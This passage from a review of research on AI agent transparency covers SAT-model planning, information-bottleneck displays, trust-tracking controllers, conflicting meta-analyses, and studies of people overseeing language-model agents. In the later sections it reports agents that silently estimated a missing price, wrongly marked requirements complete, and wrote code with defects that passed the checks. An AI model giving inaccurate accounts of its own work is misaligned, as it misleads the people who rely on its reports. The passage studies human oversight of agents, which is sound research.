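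Planning can give the operator all three levels of information in the SAT model. Suppose the operator and the planner agree before launch that Hawk will search the fence for 30 minutes, keep circling if it finds the man, and otherwise hand over to Heron. Twenty minutes into the flight, the operator knows without looking at a screen what Hawk is doing, why, and what will happen next. If the word "found" then appears, the operator also knows that Hawk will stay and Heron will not launch, so a good plan allows later messages to be shorter.

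The risk is that the agent departs from the plan without anyone noticing. The officers of the Royal Majesty knew their planned route but wrongly assumed that the ship was on it. Planning can replace a steady stream of status reports only if the system detects and reports departures from the plan, which the ship's autopilot did not do.

Some evidence supports giving people information before or after a task. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, found that people's trust in an automated car dropped temporarily after it malfunctioned or asked them to take over, and recovered as the car drove without errors. Telling people about the system beforehand prevented the drop. This may be good calibration, since a failure should not change the opinion of someone who already expected failures of that kind. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli's meta-analysis of 46 samples found that debriefing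 improved performance by about 25% on average. Most of that research studied people reviewing their work with other people, who can explain their reasoning more reliably than many agents can.

Endsley and Miller disagree more about some kinds of information than others. An agent's purpose, its rules for foreseeable problems, and its past record change slowly enough to cover in a briefing. Its current position, the age of its data, and any departure from the plan are useful only at the time. Its reasons for a decision include both kinds of information. Operators can learn in training how a planner weighs speed against fuel, but not that it is treating the service road as closed tonight.

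Systems that learn make this division harder to maintain, because facts that used to be stable start to change. Operators could learn at the start of each shift what an update changed, much as pilots read notices about closed runways before a flight. But this works only if developers know what changed, which is often hard to determine for a machine-learning system. Daniel Barber, of the technology company SoarTech, and coauthors share the concern that operators have little spare capacity during a mission, and have proposed guidelines for spreading transparency over all three periods.

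### Showing information when the operator asks

During the task, a display can show its information continuously, in a fixed sequence, or only when the operator asks for it. The National Academies committee treats the choice as unsettled. A continuous display is there when the operator needs it, but takes up space and attention the rest of the time. A fixed sequence guides operators through the agent's reasoning, but makes them sit through steps they already understand. An on-demand display takes up almost no space or attention until someone opens it.

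The committee cites a 2020 experiment by Mor Vered and colleagues in which people managing simulated vehicles either stepped through an agent's explanation in a set order or requested the parts they wanted. Those who could choose trusted the agent more and performed as well as the others, or sometimes better.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the 2025 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, being able to switch to a fuller display did not make people's decisions more accurate than a display that stayed the same. People switched on about two missions in five, more often on missions they found difficult. They seem to ask for more information when a decision feels hard, so they may not ask for it when advice is bad but seems easy to judge.

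This is a greater problem for people who monitor an agent, because no decision prompts them to ask. An operator who knows less about what Hawk is doing has less reason to look it up. On-demand display therefore suits the reasons behind a recommendation better than it suits warnings, which have to appear without being requested.

The system can also choose how much to show. Verhagen's adaptive rescue robot did this with simple rules, and left people almost as well informed as the robot that always gave its reasons did. Researchers have tried to calculate how much to show and when.

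### How much detail: the information bottleneck

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat an explanation as a simplified version of something complicated. The information bottleneck is a method for finding the simplification that keeps what matters and discards the rest. It uses three quantities:

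- X is the full detail, such as every sector around the base.
- Z is the simplified version shown to the person, such as a map with a few colored zones.
- Y is what the person needs to know, such as how important the planner considers each sector.

The method chooses Z to maximize

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

I(Y;Z) is the informativeness of the explanation, meaning how many bits it reveals about what matters. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. I(X;Z) is the explanation's complexity, meaning how many bits of the original detail it carries. The number β sets how heavily complexity is penalized, so raising it produces coarser explanations.

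Suppose the base has eight sectors and the planner scores their importance. Two sectors score 10, two score 9, two score 2 and two score 1. A designer could color the map in several ways:

| Colors on the map | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different color for each sector | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| One color for each score | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 and 9 together, 2 and 1 together | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
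| 10 and 2 together, 9 and 1 together | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| One color for everything | 0 | 0 | 16.25 |

If β is 0.5, the eight-color map is worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and the four-color map is worth 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The four-color map scores higher because eight colors give the operator no more information about importance than four do.

The third and fourth maps are equally complex and informative, but the fourth is nearly useless because it groups the most important sectors with unimportant ones. Counting bits doesn't capture this, because confusing 10 with 2 counts the same as confusing 10 with 9. Sanneman and colleagues therefore measure distortion, the average squared error of the best possible guess at each score from its color. A designer would first decide how much complexity the operator can handle, then pick the map with the least distortion at that level.

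The method is useful only if complexity tracks workload and distortion tracks misunderstanding. To test this, the researchers showed people colored maps that summarized how many points an agent would earn in each square of a five-by-five grid. Participants ranked features of the grid by value, drew the best path across it, and then rated their workload. Some maps grouped the squares by a property unrelated to points, such as column, which raised distortion without adding complexity. Another group did a similar task in which an item's value depended on its color. Each task had 45 participants after exclusions.

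The correlations were:

| Task | Distortion and correct ranking | Distortion and quality of path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | +0.53 |
| Grid, smoothly changing values | −0.97 | −0.63 | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Colors, smoothly changing values | −0.47 | No clear link | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Colors, values in steps | −0.40 | No clear link | +0.18 (not significant) |

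When the researchers pooled the two versions of each task and allowed for differences between people, complexity did predict workload in both tasks. The strong link between distortion and ranking is less surprising, because people cannot rank values that are hidden on the map. In the color task, people had to study the summary in one place and apply it in another, which may explain why a better summary did not lead to better paths.

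The researchers also knew the agent's true scoring rule, which designers of complicated AI systems usually do not. Participants had no other task and no time limit. In this model, more detail always means more work, so it includes the effort of reading a detail but not the effort that a missing detail can cause.

### A controller that chooses the display

The right amount of detail can also change from minute to minute. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a controller that estimates a person's trust in a robot and their workload, then chooses what the robot shows next. The controller cannot observe trust or workload directly, so it infers them from whether the person follows the robot's advice and how long they take to respond. It is based on a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan actions when the true state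 is uncertain.

In the experiment, people searched 15 simulated buildings per mission, half of which contained gunmen. Before each search they chose between light and heavy armor, with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. A search took seven seconds in heavy armor and three in light armor, but people in light armor lost another 20 seconds to an injury if gunmen were present. At low transparency, the robot reported whether it had found gunmen and recommended which armor to wear. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and the high level added seven thermal images that people could judge for themselves.

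Given these numbers, the bare recommendation is a poor guide. Someone who always followed it would lose an average of eight seconds per building, while someone who ignored the robot and always wore heavy armor would lose seven. Someone who knew the truth every time would lose five. The images can therefore help, but only if studying them takes less time than they save.

Akash and colleagues first ran the task with each display fixed, and used data from 196 people to estimate how trust and workload change. High transparency was usually the most likely to move people from high trust to low, probably because the images exposed the robot's mistakes. It was also the most likely to keep workload high once it was high. But medium transparency was better than low at reducing high workload. They suggest that too little information left people working out what to do, an effort the bottleneck model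 omits.

The controller then repeats three steps for each building.

In the **predict** step, it starts with b(s), its current probability that the person is in each state s. It then uses the earlier data to calculate how the state is likely to have changed after a, which covers the robot's latest advice, the display it used, and whether its previous advice was right.

**Update.** It sees the person's response o and revises the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

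b′(s′) = p(o | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ total

The sum is over the possible earlier states s, and "total" is the same expression summed over all new states s′, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Take trust alone. The controller starts with an 87% chance that the person's trust is high, which is the estimate from the data. Suppose, for illustration, that high trust has an 85% chance of lasting through the next piece of advice and low trust has a 40% chance of becoming high. The prediction is 0.87 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.40, or about 79%. The person then rejects the advice. In the fitted model, people reject advice 2.1% of the time when their trust is high and 99.7% of the time when it is low. The new probability of high trust is

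(0.79 × 0.021) ÷ (0.79 × 0.021 + 0.21 × 0.997) ≈ 7%

Workload can be inferred the same way, from response time. The fitted average is 0.7 seconds when workload is low and 3.0 seconds when it is high. A three-second response is about 30 times as likely under high workload, so it would raise a 50% chance of high workload to about 97%.

For each display, the controller has an estimate of the future cost in every state. It weights these costs by the probability of each state and picks the display with the lowest average. Suppose the cost over the rest of the mission is 60 seconds for medium transparency if trust is high and 58 if it is low, while for high transparency it is 55 and 66. Before the rejection, with a 79% probability that trust is high, the averages are about 60 for medium and 57 for high, so the controller shows the images. After the rejection, that probability is 7% and the averages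 are about 58 and 65, so the controller switches to the sensor bar.

The designer sets how much wrong decisions count relative to slow ones. When both had equal weight, the controller never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to study. With 91% or 95% of the weight on avoiding wrong decisions, it showed them mainly when the person's trust was very likely high, to guard against blind acceptance.

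Two more experiments, with 100 and 97 people, tested the controller. Among the fixed displays, high transparency led to better decisions but slower responses than low or medium transparency. Each version of the controller fell between the extremes of the fixed displays on both measures. The version with 91% of the weight on decisions led to better decisions than fixed medium transparency, but slower responses.

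The controller lets a designer trade speed against accuracy, but the experiments did not show that it improves both. A program that switched between displays at random would probably also produce intermediate speed and accuracy. To show that tracking trust and workload helps, researchers would have to compare the controller with one that used the same mix of displays but did not adapt to the person's state.

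In the worked example, a single rejection also cut the estimated probability of high trust from 79% to 7%, because trust in the model is nearly the same thing as agreeing with the latest advice. A person who trusted the robot in general but spotted one mistake in the images would get a low trust estimate, and the controller might remove the images just after they had proved useful. Questionnaires or a longer record of choices could help distinguish distrust from correctly spotting a mistake.

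The model also assumes that trust and workload do not affect each other. Akash and colleagues fitted it to people whose display never changed during a mission, but the controller sometimes changed the display from one building to the next. Frequent changes may add workload that the controller cannot account for.

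## What the reviews and meta-analyses found

Experiments on agent transparency often produce conflicting results. Since 2017, researchers have tried at least seven times to combine the findings, and their conclusions range from a large benefit to no reliable benefit.

The reviews and meta-analyses used different methods. In a narrative review, researchers describe the experiments and judge what they have in common. In a systematic review, they also set the search terms and selection rules beforehand, so that others can repeat the search. In a meta-analysis, they convert the results to a common scale and average them.

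Christopher Wickens, who also worked on the lumberjack meta-analysis, contributed to two of the most favorable reviews. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 review in which Wickens and colleagues found significant support, across 15 studies, for using transparency to counter out-of-the-loop problems. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) covered 81 studies and found a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi's 2023 University of Toronto dissertation is the most skeptical.

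| Synthesis | Studies or experiments | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara, 2017 | 5 | Narrative review | Showing the agent's reasons generally helps, but adding more sometimes harms |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, 2022 | 17 | Systematic review | Benefits for people who judge proposals or supervise, unclear for people who only monitor |
| Wickens and colleagues, 2022 | 15 | Review | Transparency counters out-of-the-loop problems |
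| Sargent and colleagues, 2023 | 81 | Meta-analysis | More accurate and faster performance, better situation awareness |
| Rajabiyazdi, 2023 | 46, with 10 in the first comparison | Systematic review and meta-analysis | No reliable average gain in task performance |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 2025 | 6, all from one research group | Meta-analysis | People accept more good advice but do not reject more bad advice |

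### Comparing experiments without averaging them

In the five experiments in Bhaskara's review, people generally performed better when they saw the agent's reasons. Results differed on how much additional information helped, and in two experiments people did worse with the most information than with less. A 2020 journal review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, which also covered five experiments, found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation correctly, but no steady improvement as displays showed more. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson's review of the same year covered five experiments too, two of which were in the journal review, so these two reviews covered only eight experiments between them.

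Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely. They found 1,575 unique articles and kept the 17 that met criteria set in advance. The studies had to be peer-reviewed experiments in safety-critical fields that compared degrees of transparency and measured situation awareness (SA), workload or performance. The search went back to 2000, but the oldest qualifying study was from 2014.

They then grouped the studies by what participants had to do:

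| Participants' job | Studies | SA | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Measured in one, where two instruments disagreed | No change | Usually more accurate, with mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Usually lower, but higher in one | Usually better, but not with the agent that ran a nuclear plant |
| Only monitor | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Measured in one, with no difference |

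None of the studies of proposals found that transparency made decisions less accurate. Bhaskara seems to contradict this because the two reviews covered different experiments. Bhaskara's five included the RoboLeader convoy missions, in which adding the age of a report undid most of the gain from showing reasons. None of the 17 in the larger review involved that task, so someone who read only that review would conclude that extra information may be useless but does no harm.

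Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate averages, because some studies reported full statistics and others almost none. Instead, they marked each result as an improvement, a decline or no effect. This method is easy to follow, but it counts a small experiment that missed a real gain as evidence of no gain. If a display helped equally in ten experiments, each as small as Rajabiyazdi's maintenance experiment and with an even chance of detecting the gain, about five would find a significant gain, and a reviewer would report mixed results.

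### How a random-effects meta-analysis works

A meta-analysis avoids that problem by using the size of each result, whether or not it was statistically significant. Size is usually measured with Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores for two groups or displays, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose operators with a plain screen judge an average of 70 plans in 100 correctly, with a standard deviation of 10. If a fuller screen raises the average to 73, d is 0.30. Rajabiyazdi calculated d for each experiment from its design, sample size and reported test statistic.

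Results differ between experiments partly by chance, because each experiment tests only some of the people it could have tested. They may also differ because the experiments used different displays, tasks and participants. In a random-effects meta-analysis, researchers assume that each experiment has its own true effect, and that these true effects vary around an average. The standard deviation of the true effects is called τ (tau).

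Take an invented case of ten experiments, each with a standard error of 0.10. The standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move a result. Researchers would combine the ten in four steps:

1. They estimate the spread. If chance were the only reason for the differences, the results would have a variance of about 0.10², or 0.01. Suppose the variance is actually 0.17. The remaining 0.16 is the estimate of τ², so τ is 0.40.
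2. They give each experiment the weight w = 1 ÷ (v + τ²), where v is its variance from chance. Here every weight is 1 ÷ 0.17, or about 5.9.
3. They calculate the weighted average of the results, which in this case is 0.30.
4. They calculate the standard error of the average, 1 ÷ √(sum of the weights). That is 1 ÷ √58.8, or 0.13.

Adding τ² to every variance makes the weights more equal. If one of the experiments had a standard error of 0.30, a researcher who assumed a single true effect would give it a ninth as much weight as each of the others. With τ at 0.40, it gets about two-thirds as much. A large experiment measures its own display precisely but provides little information about the other displays.

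The 95% confidence interval for the average is

0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.13, or about 0.05 to 0.55

This interval excludes zero, which supports the claim that transparency improves performance on average. It runs from a tiny benefit to a moderate one, but that range is for the average across many systems, and the benefit of a single new display could fall outside it.

The prediction interval answers the designer's question, because it estimates where the true effect in a new, comparable system is likely to lie. It includes both the uncertainty about the average and the spread between systems:

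0.30 ± 2.31 × √(0.40² + 0.13²), or about −0.67 to 1.27

The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.31 because ten experiments give only a rough estimate of the spread. In the example of the 100 plans, the new screen could lower the average score from 70 to 63 or raise it to 83. If the estimates are right and the true effects follow a normal curve, transparency would worsen performance in about 23% of systems.

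More experiments would do little to narrow this range:

| Experiments | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 to 0.55 | −0.67 to 1.27 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.38 | −0.50 to 1.10 |

With 100 experiments, researchers would know the average effect of transparency well, but the effect would still vary between systems as much as before. The range of effects to expect in a new system narrows only when researchers can explain why transparency helps in some systems and harms in others.

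### Why the meta-analyses disagree

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi began with 660 articles on "seeing-into" transparency and 629 more from their reference lists. Of the 46 experiments that qualified, 30 measured task performance. The first comparison pooled ten of these, in which one display showed one more type of information than the other. Rajabiyazdi writes that these ten do not allow the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. This does not mean that transparency has no effect, because an average from ten varied experiments is imprecise and a modest gain could easily go undetected.

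Sargent and colleagues had eight times as many studies, which makes an average more precise, but they also combined more kinds of disclosure. According to Pharmer and colleagues, these included the raw data behind the advice, the aid's confidence in its judgment, and instructions about how its algorithm works. Sargent and colleagues also did not specify the basis on which they compared studies, according to Rajabiyazdi's summary table. The large average gain they found could therefore reflect a strong effect of one kind of disclosure and weak effects of others.

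Rajabiyazdi's narrower comparison also combined dissimilar experiments. Some added a first piece of information to a bare screen, while others added a ninth type of information to a screen already showing eight. An operator who learns the agent's goal for the first time may gain much more than one who gets another detail on a crowded display.

Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis pooled only task performance, while the one by Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency made people depend more on automation. A merely persuasive display would also increase dependence, so greater dependence is not a benefit in itself.

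Rajabiyazdi tried to explain the differences between the ten experiments by grouping them according to how many tasks participants had to do at once, which gave groups of two, two and six. Grouping them by participants' skill put eight of the ten in one group. The standard formula for a prediction interval needs at least three studies, so it can't be used for the groups of two. Even with five or six studies, the interval is usually too wide to guide a designer.

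*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the Loft group's 2025 analysis, avoids much of this difficulty because it pooled six of the group's own experiments, all comparing a less and a more transparent display in nearly the same task of choosing between uncrewed vehicles. On average, people with the more transparent display were better at telling good advice from bad, made correct decisions faster, trusted the aid more, and had a lower workload. They were also more inclined to agree with the aid, and the gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting more good advice.

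The two newest experiments in that analysis had not found a significant gain in telling good advice from bad. Including them guards against the "file drawer" problem, in which failures go unpublished and the average of published results is therefore too high. The six experiments are easier to compare than Sargent's 81 or Rajabiyazdi's ten, but they cover only students choosing between two vehicles, so they provide no estimate of how much the effect would vary in a control room or a cockpit.

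Later papers sometimes describe the reviews as more favorable to transparency than they were. Pharmer and colleagues write that Bhaskara's journal review and van de Merwe and colleagues' review concluded that transparency is generally helpful. But Bhaskara's review found inconsistent results as transparency increased, and van de Merwe and colleagues' review found no clear pattern in studies where people only monitored the agent.

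### Problems in the underlying experiments

All 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used cumulative designs, in which each display adds information to the simpler one before it. These designs cannot separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of the amount. For example, an experimenter might compare a plan alone, the plan with reasons, and the plan with reasons and uncertainty. If people do worse with the third display, the uncertainty information may have confused them, or three kinds of information may have been too much to read.

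Researchers could separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of its amount by testing every combination. If every display shows the agent's plan, there are four to compare: the plan alone, the plan with reasons, the plan with uncertainty, and the plan with both. If uncertainty helps without reasons but not alongside them, the problem is probably the amount of information. Each extra kind of information doubles the number of displays, which may be why researchers seldom do this.

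Many experiments also combine extra information with a recommendation. In the vehicle experiments, for instance, students always saw which vehicle the aid preferred. They might have decided just as well from the extra information alone, and without a recommendation they could not have followed bad advice. For this reason, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Until more researchers do the same, a meta-analysis cannot separate the benefit of transparency about the agent from the benefit of better information about the task.

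Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review tested people without expertise in the job, mostly students or local volunteers. Four tested experts, but two of those counted ordinary car drivers as experts, leaving one study of licensed nuclear operators and one of airline pilots. Experts may gain less from an agent's reasons because they can work them out themselves, or more because they know which reasons to doubt.

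Practice also affects how much transparency helps. In the second experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 88 students worked through three blocks of 50 missions with different displays. The more transparent display made no difference to how well people told good advice from bad in the first block, but improved it by 0.60 standard deviations in the last. A short experiment could therefore miss a benefit that appears after an hour or two of use.

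The studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review had between 10 and 176 participants. If ten people each used two displays and the true gain were 0.43 standard deviations, the experiment would find a significant gain only about one time in four. With so few people, the observed gain would have to be at least 0.72 standard deviations to be significant, so a significant result would overstate the benefit by about two-thirds or more. If researchers published only the significant results, averaging them would not remove the error.

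Rajabiyazdi found that many researchers had reported their results incompletely, selectively, or in a form that a meta-analysis could not use. The dissertation had not yet assessed publication bias or study quality. It also had not pooled the results on trust, workload and SA, so its skeptical conclusion applies only to task performance.

Situation awareness (SA) is the central concept in the theory, yet only 12 of the 46 experiments Rajabiyazdi reviewed measured it, while 38 measured trust. Only five of the 17 studies van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed measured SA, workload and performance together. These reviews therefore provide little evidence on whether transparency improves performance by improving SA, as the theory predicts, or in some other way.

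Researchers also often test their own ideas. Jessie Chen, who led development of the SAT model, coauthored most of the experiments in Bhaskara's review, and the Loft group pooled its own studies. Among the skeptics, Greg Jamieson mentored Rajabiyazdi and had run the nuclear experiments in which the benefits of transparency did not extend to an agent that ran the plant. This doesn't imply bad faith, and both the Army researchers and the Loft group published results that went against their expectations. But researchers choose tasks, displays and measures that fit their own ideas, so results from a laboratory with no stake in a framework would be more persuasive.

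### One principle or many interventions?

Skraaning and Jamieson describe transparency as the long-held design principle that operators should be able to observe directly what automation is responsible for, what it can do, what it is trying to do, and what effects it has. The best argument for the principle is that someone expected to correct a machine needs some information about what it is doing, as the pilots of the 737 MAX did. Most of the experiments compared a display with a fuller one, so they measured the benefit of additional information. A small average gain from adding more does not justify withholding basic information.

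The evidence also tends to favor transparency across quite different tasks. Only two of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found that transparency raised workload, and accuracy improved more often than it declined. Designers have to make decisions before anyone has tested their system, so a general tendency is the best guide they have at that stage. In the invented case, transparency would improve performance in about 77% of systems, so a designer who knew nothing else should choose it and then test it. Transparency can also be a sound principle even though some designers apply it badly.

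Skeptics can answer that "transparency" covers many different interventions. Pharmer and colleagues tested two of them in a simulated ship collision-avoidance task. In one experiment, they told 72 students beforehand which factors the advice depended on, including an easily understood rule of the road, and these students followed the aid more often and steered more safely than those in an earlier study. In another experiment, showing the aid's confidence beside its advice brought no benefit. The comparison with the earlier study is imperfect because the researchers had also changed the aid's algorithm, but the results give no reason to expect the two kinds of disclosure to work equally well.

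On this view, the average effect of transparency is a poor guide to any particular design because it combines different kinds of information. An average across all road signs, including street names, would similarly mislead a town choosing a sign for a dangerous junction. The National Academies committee, which is much more favorable to transparency, also found that the information shown varies widely between studies and that researchers do not yet know which kinds are most valuable. In a talk to TorCHI, a human-computer interaction group in Toronto, Rajabiyazdi went further, saying there was little evidence that transparency is a generalizable principle, since different versions of it have produced contradictory results even in similar settings.

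The skeptics' objection is strongest when defenders of the principle credit successes to transparency but blame every failure on a poor display, because then no experiment could show that the principle is wrong. To make it testable, its defenders would have to specify beforehand what a good display contains, for which operators and for which decisions. Rajabiyazdi recommends that researchers follow common reporting standards and adopt a logic model. This is a diagram linking what a display discloses to the changes it should cause in the operator, and then to the outcome.

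With enough experiments described in that way, researchers could group studies by the information shown and the decision the operator faces, then see whether the spread between systems shrinks. If τ fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within such groups, designers could rely on a principle that applied under stated conditions. If it stayed near 0.40, they would have to test each new display.

The Loft group's experiments suggest that small details of experimental design can change the measured effect of transparency. In the first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people had six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, and the two displays appeared in random order. The more transparent display did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. When the researchers removed the preview and showed each display in its own block, the result moved closer to their earlier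 findings. Because they changed both features at once, they could not tell which had weakened the effect.

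## Transparency of agents built on language models

In most of the experiments that the reviews covered, a designer decided what the operator would see. An agent built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, writes much of what the operator sees. It takes a request in ordinary words, carries it out by reading files, running programs or using websites, and describes its work as it goes. The operator has to check both the work and the description, because either can be wrong.

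Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

### Plans, logs, reasoning and summaries

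Agents of this kind usually disclose four things. The wording in the middle column is illustrative.

| Disclosure | In the aquarium task | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find the pass prices, find the ticket prices, multiply by four, subtract | 1 |
| Log of steps, often with screenshots | Opened the ticket page, selected two adults | 1 |
| Written reasoning | No price found for the five-year-old, so use an estimate | 2 |
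| Closing summary | The family would save this amount | Mostly 1, with some of 2 |

A plan belongs at level 1, even though it looks ahead, because it states what the agent intends to do, not what it expects to happen. These agents usually leave out level 3, the forecast and its uncertainty. Aquarium ticket prices vary by day, so the agent could have forecast at the start that the answer would depend on when the family went.

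Agents often don't tell users even how long a task will take. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour." People who stayed to watch felt they were wasting time, and those who left lost track of the work.

Builders of these systems also want to disclose what the systems cannot do, which the SAT levels barely cover. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents. Some wanted users to know the limits of a tool, which product descriptions rarely mention. Others thought of transparency mainly as a way for developers to find faults, and wanted logs of every message between agents. Logs that suit a developer could overwhelm a family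 using the system to plan a trip to the aquarium.

### Small errors in long logs

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran the aquarium task and two others at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read everything the agent had written, but 10 of the 12 completed aquarium attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the child's ticket price because it could not find one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment.

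Participants described the log as long and repetitive. Many looked only at the final answer unless something seemed odd, so they could miss an incorrect price for a child, which doesn't make the total look odd.

The researchers then tried three ways of condensing a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked paragraph and 65% with the specification. Each format was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows the process clearly but hides a step that the agent carried out badly.

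The last study combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
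| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster but did not find more of them. The averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the original display.

The rise in confidence is worrying, and the check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to it. The researchers placed the marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green check. The evidence is limited because 12 participants are too few for a precise estimate. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

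### Defects that passed the tests

Programming is a good setting for studying oversight because researchers can tell for certain whether code works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short tasks each with an agent that wrote the code. Participants had to run an automatic check before handing in each task, and had been told that it covered only basic functions. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that failed the check in two, and had a silent defect that passed it in the other two. One silent defect made a program that was supposed to total a customer's charges ignore refunds instead of subtracting them.

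Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects. After 34 of those 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check the code, as a count of how far each attempt got shows:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
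| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop came between the first two stages, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. To expose the missing refunds, someone had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total was not zero. In five attempts, the person produced evidence of a defect but did not understand what it meant.

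Knowledge of the job helped more than familiarity with agents. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely used them. This matches the hint from the vehicle experiments that transparency works best for people who could do the job themselves. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

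The study also found signs of complacency like those in the robot experiments. When a silent defect immediately followed a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to relax them, but only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Making a finished run easier to check

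A clearer record of an agent's run can help if it lets people compare one source with another. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, built software that turns a finished run into a graph, with boxes for the steps and lines showing where the data went. Twenty regular users of agents judged whether runs had succeeded. They judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions with only the usual chat window and in 15 of 23 when they also had the graph.

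| What had gone wrong | Chat only | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request sent two groups of articles to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out one of the lists that the job needed | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old reviews but did not filter them out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped participants most when an error changed the graph's shape. When the list was missing, they could see two branches where there should have been three. The graph helped little when they had to recognize that a place on a CV did not exist.

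People who compared sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, which could explain part of the gap. A larger problem is that every run in the comparison contained an error, so a graph that made people suspicious of everything would have produced the same improvement. Only a test that included correct runs could rule this out.

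### Trust in written reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes as it works toward an answer, and it looks like ideal level 2 information. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng et al., 2025) tested whether people notice when this reasoning is flawed. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step judgment of whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The researchers left some chains of thought intact and damaged others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

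| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

People's trust in the model correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82) and more weakly with spotting an error (−0.45). People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. A confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "clearly," lowered error detection from 47% to 41% without changing trust.

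Someone who agrees with a moral verdict has some reason to trust the system that reached it, so the high correlation does not by itself show bad judgment. Moral questions also lack answers that people can look up. The result on missing steps seems more likely to apply to agents doing practical work. People can point to a contradiction, but to notice a missing step they have to know what belongs there. Park and colleagues gave six models the same task, and missing steps were also the hardest for them to detect, so asking a second model to review the reasoning would not solve the problem.

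### When the account does not match the action

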